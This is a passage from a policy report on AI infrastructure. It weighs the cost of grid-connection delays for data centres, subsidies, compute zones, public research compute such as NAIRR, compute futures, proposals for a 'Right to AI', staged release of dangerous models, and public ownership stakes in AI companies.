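2. The owner pays for construction, chips, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes over twelve years of operation. At the end, the site is worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.
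3. The model discounts future money by 6 percent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less today.
4. It averages two cases, one where the site runs on gas until the grid connection is ready and one where it waits for the grid.

The figure for an American site is about $10 billion. The table shows how much different setbacks would reduce it. The last column multiplies the results by ten to approximate a one-gigawatt site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not model.

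| Setback | Loss for a 100-megawatt site | Loss for a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million | $5.5 billion |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | $4.4 billion |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million | $3.4 billion |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | $1.7 billion |
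| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million | $1.7 billion |

If a one-gigawatt site due to open in January 2029 has to wait until January 2030 for its grid connection, its owner loses about $5.5 billion in value, or $15 million a day. The owner would be better off paying double for electricity throughout the life of the site if that got it connected on time. If gas turbines could run 300 megawatts of the site from the start, only the other 700 would be late, and the loss would fall to about $3.9 billion.

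In the model, a year's delay postpones the site's income instead of cancelling it, and postpones most of the costs too. This is why the loss is small compared with the nearly $2 billion a month that the site could take in at full capacity. At a 6 percent discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less, so discounting alone explains nearly all of the loss. The true cost could be higher for a company racing its competitors, because customers may not wait. It could be lower if a later start allowed the owner to buy much better chips.

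How soon a site gets power clearly matters more than most governments have assumed, but its ranking depends on which setbacks are compared. A year is a long delay, and changes in the other factors could be larger than those in the table. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier. But the government bears the cost of the tax holiday, whereas issuing a permit faster would cost it very little.

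Customer demand matters more than any of this. In the model, a 5 percent increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent, which is more than a one-year delay lowers it.

### Special compute zones

IFP proposed special compute zones in early 2025, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. In each zone, the government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Suitable places include federal land, existing nuclear sites and the sites of retiring coal plants, which already have heavy-duty power lines. The government would speed up environmental reviews, use its emergency industrial powers to ease permitting and relieve supply shortages, and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign states.

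This exchange makes the proposal more than a favour to the industry. A company that pays for first-rate security on its own may fall behind competitors that don't, so all of them spend too little. Companies want electricity badly enough to accept a security requirement in return. Based on the Carnegie figures, if a zone gets a one-gigawatt site running a year early, the company should be willing to accept conditions costing up to $5.5 billion.

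The government loses the bargaining power a federal zone gives it if companies can get electricity just as fast elsewhere. A developer that can build in Texas within 18 months has little reason to accept tougher security rules for a place in the zone. The government would also need a way to enforce those rules once the site had power, perhaps by making its operating permit depend on regular security inspections.

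### Loans and tax credits

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House for federal support in October 2025. He wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to makers of AI servers and electrical transformers. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, more federal finance for power lines, and a national reserve of materials such as copper and aluminium.

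The requested help for transformer factories could shorten the wait for everyone who needs a grid connection, including hospitals and housing developments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support it if production is limited by a lack of money rather than a shortage of workers or materials. A tax credit for data centres would mostly pay companies to build what they are already building. OpenAI priced its 10-gigawatt plan at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If the 35 percent credit for chip factories applied to the whole cost, taxpayers would pay $17.5 billion per gigawatt, more than three times what the owner would lose from a year's delay.

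Government loans make the most sense for power plants that private lenders find too risky. IFP's examples are advanced geothermal plants and small nuclear reactors, whose cost and construction time nobody yet knows. These plants also take longer to pay back than an AI data centre may last. They would still be useful to other customers if the AI boom ended, though few will be ready soon.

### On-site power and flexible connections

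Many developers have stopped waiting and are installing their own gas turbines. Elon Musk's xAI has roughly 460 megawatts of them at its Colossus site in Tennessee. According to the Carnegie figures, paying twice the usual price for turbines is worthwhile if they save three months.

On-site gas power worked best for the companies that built it first. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says its turbines are sold out through 2028. The IEA calculates that a site with its own gas supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, because turbines break down and AI's power use swings sharply. It doubts that on-site power will be faster for data centres in general, and expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of it by 2030. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, developers have proposed 70 gigawatts but are building only 5.6. Gas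 turbines also pollute the air around them and emit carbon dioxide. One plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco.

Agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain may be a better way for data centres to skip the queue. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could together fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if they could cut their grid use 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, batteries could supply some of the power, and companies could move some work to another region.

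OpenAI's papers favour this approach. Lehane asked federal regulators to connect large customers sooner if they can cut their demand, and said OpenAI designs its sites to do so. He also said it works with local utilities to add capacity and wants to send surplus power from its own plants to the grid. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, federal regulators have approved such a connection for large customers of the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States.

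With a flexible connection, a one-gigawatt site that earned nothing for 88 hours each year would lose at most about $240 million a year, or $2.9 billion over twelve years. Connecting six or seven months earlier would make up for that, so AI chips are not too expensive to switch off for those hours. Flexible connections need almost no public money, and should come before subsidies.

### The comparison with China

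Lehane's best-known figures for new generating capacity in 2024, 429 gigawatts in China and 51 in the United States, are close to the official ones. China's National Energy Administration reported total capacity of about 3,350 gigawatts at the end of 2024, around 430 more than a year earlier. The EIA counted about 49 gigawatts of large new plants and batteries in the United States that year.

Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at any moment. A nuclear reactor runs close to full power for most of the year, while a solar farm produces nothing at night and averages perhaps a seventh of its capacity in China. A battery generates no electricity. About 277 of China's new gigawatts were solar and 80 were wind, and the American total included 30 gigawatts of solar and 10 of batteries. At typical output for each kind of plant, China's additions would supply an average of something like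 95 gigawatts and America's about 11. China still leads by about eight to one, but both totals are far smaller than the capacity figures. Lehane is wrong to call China's additions "more than half of all global electricity growth", because he is counting capacity and not electricity generated.

The same confusion weakens his proposed target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports a forecast by the consulting firm ICF that works out to nearly 100 gigawatts a year, counted from mid-2026. Yet ICF also expects two major grids to have no spare capacity for growing demand after 2027: ERCOT in Texas and PJM, which covers 13 states in the East and Midwest. The United States could therefore almost reach the target and still run short. A target for electricity available during the hours of highest demand would be more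 useful.

China's electricity supply also helps its AI industry less than the comparison suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as America in 2025, and that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Another 100 gigawatts would therefore not increase its computing capacity today. The United States is closer to the opposite position, with the chips but not enough sites with power to run them. If China learned to make advanced chips in quantity or could freely import them, its electricity would become a large advantage.

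### Who pays for the grid?

OpenAI and Anthropic say AI companies should "pay their own way". How well this would protect households depends on which costs the companies cover.

A data centre pays for the electricity it uses, and often for the line that connects it to the grid. But the utility may also have to build a power plant or strengthen lines far away to serve it. Regulators normally let a utility recover such investments from all its customers over several decades. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on upgrades for a data centre and needs $100 million a year to recover the cost. If the data centre uses only half the power it asked for and pays in proportion, the utility still needs the other $50 million. If 500,000 households cover that equally, each pays an extra $100 a year.

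A contract can prevent this by requiring the company to pay for the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it all, and to put up a deposit in case it leaves. Utility Dive reports that special tariffs for large customers are spreading as states get more involved.

Protecting households from higher market prices is harder. When a data centre competes for limited supply, everyone who buys from that market pays more, even if the company pays all its own bills. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available. Its independent monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of a single auction. To avoid raising other people's bills, a company would have to add new supply, ideally before its data centre opened.

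Data centres do not always push electricity prices up. The IEA compares the grid to an airline route, where steady passenger numbers spread the fixed costs and make each ticket cheaper. A large, predictable customer may therefore lower prices in a region with spare power plants. Regions that are short of capacity, as PJM and Texas soon will be, have to build more, and the new plants and lines may cost more than the old ones.

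### If demand falls

The chips in a data centre last about four years, while a transmission line can last forty. If AI companies stop expanding in 2029, someone will still have to finish paying for the line. It will be a stranded asset, an investment that can no longer earn back its cost.

Electricity demand could slump if investors lose confidence, or if AI's energy use per task falls faster than the number of tasks grows. Even during a boom, a utility may build too much, because data centres fill up gradually and often reserve more grid capacity than they first need.

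Long contracts with deposits are the best protection, and strong companies can afford them. These contracts offer less protection when the customer is a new firm with large debts, because it might go bankrupt in the same slump. Governments can reduce the damage by favouring power lines and plants in places where other customers would want the electricity, and by avoiding public guarantees for those that would serve only one data centre.

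### Local opposition

Residents near a proposed data centre may face higher electricity bills, more noise and dirtier air, while most of the profits go elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data centres are unpopular in polls. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have all attracted developers, have proposed laws to block new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium. Some opponents also want to stop AI from taking people's jobs, and changing how electricity is billed would not address that concern.

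Governments can override local objections, and IFP lists limited local control as an advantage of federal land. Overriding objections might save months on one project but delay the next by years if angry residents sue or elect people who promise to stop construction. Developers can afford to offer host communities more. At $15 million for each day of delay, a company with a one-gigawatt site could give its host county $100 million and still come out ahead if that saved a week.

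### The effect on the economy

OpenAI's forecast that AI infrastructure would add about 5 percent to GDP looks far too high so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the build-out had raised American GDP about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend is 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of this extra spending goes on imports, which don't count towards American production, leaving about 0.3 percent of GDP. He then uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effects on jobs, prices and interest rates. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, the gain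 in GDP is about 0.6 percent.

These figures seem to clash with Furman's calculation from a year earlier, which counted the spending without subtracting imports. Fortune (2025) reported his finding that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He warned at the time that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the University of Hawaiʻi, that without the boom growth would be slower but the country would not be in recession.

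Furman's new estimate may be too low. In *What If?*, he notes that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small effects and handles supply chains and finance poorly. It also leaves out any productivity gains from people using AI, which could eventually matter much more than construction. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that those gains have been small so far.

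The boom may also be taking resources from other industries. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, and spending on factory construction is down 22 percent in a year. Furman's model implies that higher interest rates caused some of this, though it doesn't show how much. In an economy near full employment, subsidised data centres would compete for resources with the factories that industrial policy is usually meant to encourage.

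### What would subsidies add?

Private companies are already paying for data centres and chips on a scale no government programme approaches. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a state-backed effort to keep AI infrastructure in democracies, but they agree with free-market critics that subsidising electricity for data centres would probably waste money. They argue that a site that can get power will earn enough without subsidies.

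That holds while AI companies' revenues keep growing. The best argument for public money is that a country might still need the computing capacity after investors stop paying for it, for instance if lenders panic shortly before AI becomes decisive for national defence. A government that believed this could promise to buy a fixed amount of computing time in a slump, which would cost nothing while the boom lasted. Paying companies now would do little to prepare for a slump.

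Private investors are less likely to fund long-distance power lines that serve many customers or the first few plants of a new type. They also won't pay for enough protection against foreign spies. Public spending on these would add to what private investors fund.

People who want to slow AI development have more reason to object to faster permits than to subsidies. If the wait for power is what most limits new data centres, shortening it will speed up frontier AI more than a tax credit would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to stay ahead without accelerating the overall build-out. But their reforms would shorten the wait in the United States and allied countries without slowing China, so the world would probably build faster. A government worried about this could reserve faster permits for sites whose owners accept independent safety tests as well as security rules.

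## Who would get access to compute and to the strongest models?

Private companies will own most of the new data centres, so they will decide who uses them unless governments step in. Proposals for wider "access to AI" cover three things. A university researcher may need compute to build a model or study how one works. A student or shop owner only needs to use a finished model such as ChatGPT. A hospital's security team may want a model that its developer is holding back because it is too good at hacking. The United States has a small but working programme for researchers and a voluntary arrangement for models that developers hold back. It has no programme that guarantees everyone access to a finished model.

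### Computing time for researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free computing time. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, runs the program and started it as a pilot in January 2024. The computers belong to universities, federal agencies and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, a gift it describes in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

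The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but the NSF is making it permanent. In September it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award, $7 million a year, pays for a national portal, training and technical support. NAIRR's capacity will still depend on contributions from other agencies and from companies, and the companies can withdraw theirs.

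Through the NAIRR Pilot, a team that wants to test its code can submit a short description and get a small, capped amount of computing time within two weeks. Larger projects usually last a year and go through peer review. For these, teams that applied by the 15th of one month normally had an answer by the end of the next. In 2024, according to the pilot, reviewers considered whether a project was feasible and ready to start, whether it needed advanced computers, and how much experience the team had with them. The experience criterion favours laboratories that already have such computers, though newcomers can start with the small awards. If a good proposal needs more time than a machine has free, NAIRR tries to move it to another machine.

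Bruch reports that about 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years, or roughly one a day for the whole country.

### What a public allocation can do

Granted AI, a website that lists grants, values NAIRR awards at about $30,000 to $500,000 each. If an hour on one H100 chip costs $2.50, a $250,000 award is worth 100,000 chip-hours. British awards under UKRI's *AIRR Innovator Route* are about the same size.

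AI companies rarely publish how much compute their best models take, so this comparison assumes a company trains a frontier model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. That is 240 million chip-hours, or 2,400 times the researcher's award.

| Amount of compute | Chip-hours | How long it would last in the frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a small project at UCAR, a publicly funded research centre | 2,500 | 90 seconds |
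| NAIRR award worth $250,000 | 100,000 | 1 hour |
| Voltage Park's whole donation | 1 million | 10 hours |
| Assumed frontier training run | 240 million | 100 days |

The real gap is wider, because the company's newer chips do more work in an hour than an H100. Giving one team the whole of NAIRR would not close it either. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. If that figure refers to the kind of arithmetic used in AI training, it equals roughly 3,800 H100s, which would need about seven years to supply 240 million chip-hours.

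Researchers can still do a lot with 100,000 chip-hours. Giving an existing model some extra training might take eight chips for a day, so a team could run about 500 such experiments, or more than 30 repeats of Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method. It could also train a small model of perhaps 7 billion weights from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of text, but that would use nearly the whole award, leaving little for failed attempts.

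The team could not train a frontier model, or check whether a safety method that works on a small model still works on one trained with thousands of times more compute. More chips would only partly solve this, because companies keep the weights of their best models private. According to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, NAIRR offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits only let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, but they need its weights to study what happens inside it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that uses NAIRR, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

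A good reason to expand NAIRR is to pay for research that the frontier companies have little incentive to do or publish, such as independent tests of their safety claims. Helping universities compete with those companies is a poor reason, because even a tenfold increase in funding would not be enough.

### California's unfunded computer

A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, provides for a 14-member group to design CalCompute, a state public cloud that would be "fully owned and hosted", preferably within the University of California. The group's report, due on 1 January 2027, must estimate the cost and recommend how to choose users and projects, so CalCompute has no allocation rules yet. OpenAI opposed an earlier bill that also contained CalCompute.

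But under the California Government Code, this part of the law takes effect only when the state funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still asking for that money and said the group could not form without it. In August the state's register of official reports listed the deadline but no report. A nonprofit also called CalCompute has been seeking about $13,700 in donations to write a report itself.

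Owning the computers would protect California from donors who change their minds. But the state would also have to replace the chips every four years or so to avoid offering researchers outdated machines.

### A market for computing time

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed a cheaper way to help universities and start-ups get compute. Large cloud providers often require long contracts from companies that need a lot of compute, and smaller users cannot afford such contracts. The administration wanted to help industry develop spot markets, where people buy computing time for immediate use at the current price, and forward markets, where they agree today on a price for computing time they will use later. Oil and grain are already traded in both ways.

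CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, has designed two futures (standardised forward contracts) that follow the rental prices of two Nvidia chips. Its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month.

Suppose a start-up plans to rent 64 H100s for a month next spring, and the price is now $2.50 per GPU per hour. It buys 64 contracts at that price. If the price rises to $3.50, its rent goes up by $46,720, but it gains about the same amount on the contracts. If the price falls, it pays less rent but loses money on the contracts. Either way, the computing time costs about $116,800.

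This works only if the start-up's rent moves with the price index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that the price of capacity depends on the chip, the location and the terms of the contract. Futures also don't help a researcher who cannot afford $116,800. A spot market would help small users more directly, because a company with idle chips over a weekend could sell the hours cheaply.

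CME hoped to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026 but did not expect to have regulatory approval by then, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, asked for comments on compute futures and received more than 100. In mid-November, other exchanges were also still seeking approval, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*.

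### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

Most people will never train a model, so for them access means being able to use one. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy chief set out a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). He compared AI to electricity and clean water and wrote that useful, free tools should be widely available, but that this "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

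The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April 2026 paper likened the spread of AI to mass literacy campaigns and to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. OpenAI wants free or low-cost access and training, including for schools, libraries and underserved communities. In June, its chief executive and chief scientist returned to the example of electricity in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which describes electricity reaching an American country town in the 1920s.

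The comparison with electricity is only partly right. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms had no power, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to them. The federal government lent money to customer-owned cooperatives, which built the lines. A house with an internet connection needs no new line to get AI, and Lehane notes that most people who use OpenAI's products already do so for free. These users lack the allowance for heavier use, access to stronger models, or the skill to use them well. Users of a subsidised chatbot would also own no part of the service, whereas the farmers owned their power lines through the cooperatives.

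Literacy is a good comparison for training people to use AI but a poor one for chatbot subscriptions. People who learn to read keep the skill without depending on a company, whereas a chatbot's owner can raise the price or withdraw access.

AI also costs money every time someone uses it. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, point to the tension between promising everyone AI and running it on limited energy and computing resources. A government could not promise unlimited use, so a legal right would have to specify how much use it covers and who must provide it, but Lehane specifies neither.

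### Who would be paid?

If governments pay for access, much of the money will go to AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, objects that OpenAI moves straight from the needs of schools and libraries to a request for public support for faster energy construction. The two are connected, since serving more people takes more power. But a subsidised power line would also serve OpenAI's paying customers, so the needs of schools and libraries cannot justify the whole subsidy.

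OpenAI has made a similar proposal for scientists. In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, Park (2025), who leads OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, urged the White House to create a National Frontier AI Access Allocation, which would give researchers time on advanced models as observatories give astronomers time on telescopes. Park also supported NAIRR and suggested that the government buy capacity from OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Scientists might benefit a great deal, but OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it would be one of the main sellers. The government could reduce that conflict by letting scientists spend their allocation with any supplier, including one that runs free models.

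At $10 per user per month, an AI subscription for each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $32 billion a year. The University of California's earlier contract with OpenAI set that rate as its minimum, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, welcomes the idea of libraries as places to use AI but complains that they would have no say in governing it. Libraries would have more influence if they could choose their own supplier and leave a bad one.

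### Four ways to provide a finished model

Governments could give people vouchers, buy subscriptions for them, build a public model, or rely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

| Route | Who gets the money | Who controls the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | AI companies that users choose | Those companies | May push up prices when compute is scarce |
| Public procurement | The company that wins the contract | That company | Access ends with the contract |
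| Public model | Public staff and suppliers of chips | A government or university | High cost, and a risk of political interference |
| Open weights | Whoever supplies the computers | Whoever runs the model | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026), by a legal scholar at the University of Texas, sets out the most detailed voucher plan. Congress would give every American a monthly allowance of AI tokens to spend with any certified company, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices. The money could come from a charge on large AI companies' revenue or from an existing fund that subsidises internet access.

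Frazier worries about a tenant who has only a free chatbot when the landlord's lawyer has AI tools. He cites research by Julian Nyarko of Stanford in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. That suggests AI could help the tenant, but it doesn't show whether the tenant needs more than a free model. Tokens are an awkward unit for vouchers because a token from a frontier model can cost many times as much as one from a small model. A dollar allowance would be simpler and would buy more as prices fell. If data centres were already full, though, vouchers would increase demand without increasing the supply of chips, and some of the public money would be spent on higher prices.

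Frazier would rather people choose among companies than receive Sam Altman's "Universal Basic Compute", which would give everyone a share of one future OpenAI model. He also criticises Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who published a long essay on superintelligence in August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta would offer everyone free or affordable tools and sell extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". An auction allocates scarce chips efficiently in the sense that they go to the highest bidder, but it does not guarantee any compute to a tenant who is bidding against a law firm.

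Public procurement is faster because a university can buy an existing product. The University of California announced a new ChatGPT deal for its students in November 2026, before it had finished the purchase agreement. Its administrators say they don't want to depend on one vendor. Lehane's proposals for easy switching would help, since students could take their saved work and preferences to another service if the university changed vendors.

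California's community colleges want to rely less on commercial suppliers, so they have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop their own AI network. They expect it to cost a "fraction" of what companies charge. With about two million students, the colleges would spend around $10 per student for the year, compared with $120 at the University of California's old price. The cost per user would be higher if the $21 million excludes running costs or if few students use the network. The money would also not cover training a new frontier model, since the assumed 100-day training run alone would cost $600 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The colleges would probably have to run open-weight models, which others have already paid to train.

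A government that trained its own model could publish the training data and let outsiders examine everything. It could also shape the model's answers on political subjects. That risk is a good reason to give control to universities or an independent body instead of a ministry.

Open-weight models are the only ones that people can keep using whatever the developer later decides. They aren't free, because a large one still needs expensive chips. But several cloud companies can compete to run the same model. A public computer such as CalCompute would be more useful if good open-weight models remained available. Even a college that prefers a commercial product would get a better price if it could credibly threaten to run an open model instead.

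The drawback of open weights is that publication is permanent. A developer can't switch off the copies if it finds that a published model can help people make biological weapons, and users can train away the safeguards. OpenAI's proposed containment playbooks cover this case, but once thousands of people have a copy, officials could do little more than limit the damage.

### Models that developers hold back

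A developer can release a dangerous model in stages, perhaps starting with security teams and vetted scientists and later giving the public a version with more safeguards. OpenAI wants the strictest rules to apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced models", which would let everyone else keep using ordinary AI. The rules would apply above all to models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

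The case for early access is strongest in computer security, the subject of Trump's June order. If software companies need 30 days to fix the flaws that a new model can find, releasing it to everyone on the same day gives attackers a month to exploit those flaws. A short delay for a few models does the public little harm compared with what a serious attack on hospitals or power companies could do.

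Critics reply that such controls protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this concern because its scope is narrow, and a start-up with a modest model would face no extra rules. But the rules would start applying just as a start-up became good enough to threaten the leaders. And if the authorities required developers to be able to recall their models, no one could publish the weights of a frontier model, and the strongest AI would be available only from the companies that sell it.

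Early access can also favour large customers. A bank that gets a stronger model three months before its smaller competitors may use it for much more than security. Zuckerberg objects more generally that "extreme concentration of power" cannot be the only safe path, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. He also argues that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals. He has a commercial interest in this, but his worry about concentrated power is still reasonable.

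Zuckerberg proposes giving the technology to everyone. In his view, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into every system, but if everyone had one, every system would become more secure. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* objects that he leaves out the case where everyone has some access but a few people have far more compute. His argument also depends on defence keeping up with attack. That is plausible for software, where a model that finds a flaw can often help to fix it, but much less plausible for biology, where someone could release a virus long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

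Advocates of slowing down reject the choice between control by a few owners and access for everyone, because if nobody can control a superintelligent system, it is dangerous whoever has access to it. In response to Zuckerberg's essay, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called for governments to pause advanced AI development and favour "controllable AI tools", according to Fortune (2026).

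How much people are harmed by waiting for the strongest models depends on what they use AI for. A patient who wants a diagnosis explained loses little if someone else has a better model, and this year's best abilities will probably be much cheaper next year. A tenant in court or a small firm facing a larger competitor loses more, because they need AI as good as the other side's. Amodei's proposal to give people facing government action AI as capable as the government's would cover one such case.

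Governments could make staged release fairer by limiting how long a developer may hold a model back for safety reasons, publishing the criteria for early access, and reserving places for independent researchers and small hospitals. They could also bar early users from using the model for anything except defence, although that would be hard to enforce.

The developers' own employees get the earliest access, and none of these rules would affect them. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR estimates, a company's private use of its best model may be worth more than anything it sells. OpenAI proposes monitoring so that "no individual or internal faction" can secretly use AI to gain power. That would protect against disloyal employees, but the company could still openly use an unreleased model to build the next one.

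## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, which the company reportedly discussed with the Trump administration in 2026, would be worth about $125 per American and might pay each of them $5 a year. To replace even a tenth of American wages, the public would need a much larger share of AI companies worth many times what they are worth today. But a government that owned that much of the industry would lose a lot of money whenever it regulated the industry strictly.

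### From a policy paper to a Senate bill

In February 2025 Trump issued an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run investment fund, but he did not cite AI as a reason. OpenAI linked such a fund to AI in its April 2026 paper, which proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". In the passage Noema quotes, the fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance it.

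Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, went much further, telling the Senate on 1 June that the public should take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Four days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in them too. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and that Anthropic was "sitting it out". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump describing the public's role as "a partnership in this revolution". Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments. "Pre-distribution" usually means giving people assets before the gains arrive, instead of taxing the gains afterwards.

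Sanders published his bill on 18 June. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. He wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had been discussing a gift of 1 to 5 percent with White House officials for more than a year.

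The idea is popular. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Opponents had not yet spent much money campaigning against the idea.

None of these plans had given the public a stake in a frontier AI company by the end of October 2026. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected some large public pension plans to profit from the AI boom "long before those proposals come to fruition". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a government could now buy them on the stock market. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. He can introduce it again under a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it, and Trump has shown more interest in gifts from the companies than in taking a half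 stake in them.

### Five ways to get a stake

| Method | Who bears the cost | What law it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Donated shares | Existing shareholders | Authority to accept and hold the gift, and an act of Congress to pay citizens from it |
| Purchase | Taxpayers | Money from Congress, or an existing programme that allows it |
| Levy paid in shares | Existing shareholders | A tax law |
| Warrants | Existing shareholders, if the company's value rises | A condition in a loan, grant or contract programme |
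| Broad index fund | Taxpayers, or the companies if a levy supplies the shares | A law that creates the fund and finances it |

A gift is the simplest method. OpenAI would issue five new shares for every 95 that exist and give them to the government, so its current owners would keep 95 percent of the company. Some federal agencies already have permission to accept gifts, but only Congress can authorise payments to citizens. Trump's 2025 order did not create a fund, and no executive order could, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whom Leddy cites in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

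Buying 5 percent of OpenAI would cost $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, almost five times what the government put into Intel. If the government borrows to buy the shares at a fair price, the public gains only if they later earn more than the interest on the debt. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counts more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration has taken shares. The administration has used the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, a law on emergency industrial powers, and has converted federal loans into shares. These methods suit companies with federal grants or loans to exchange for shares, and AI developers mostly have neither.

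With a levy, companies pay a tax in shares instead of money. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed a levy under which companies above a certain valuation would give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If a company issued new shares to pay this and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 5 percent of the company after two years, 22 percent after ten and half after 28. Its stake would exceed the one in Altman's reported offer in a little over two years. Opponents would probably challenge any such levy in court. They could argue that it takes property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

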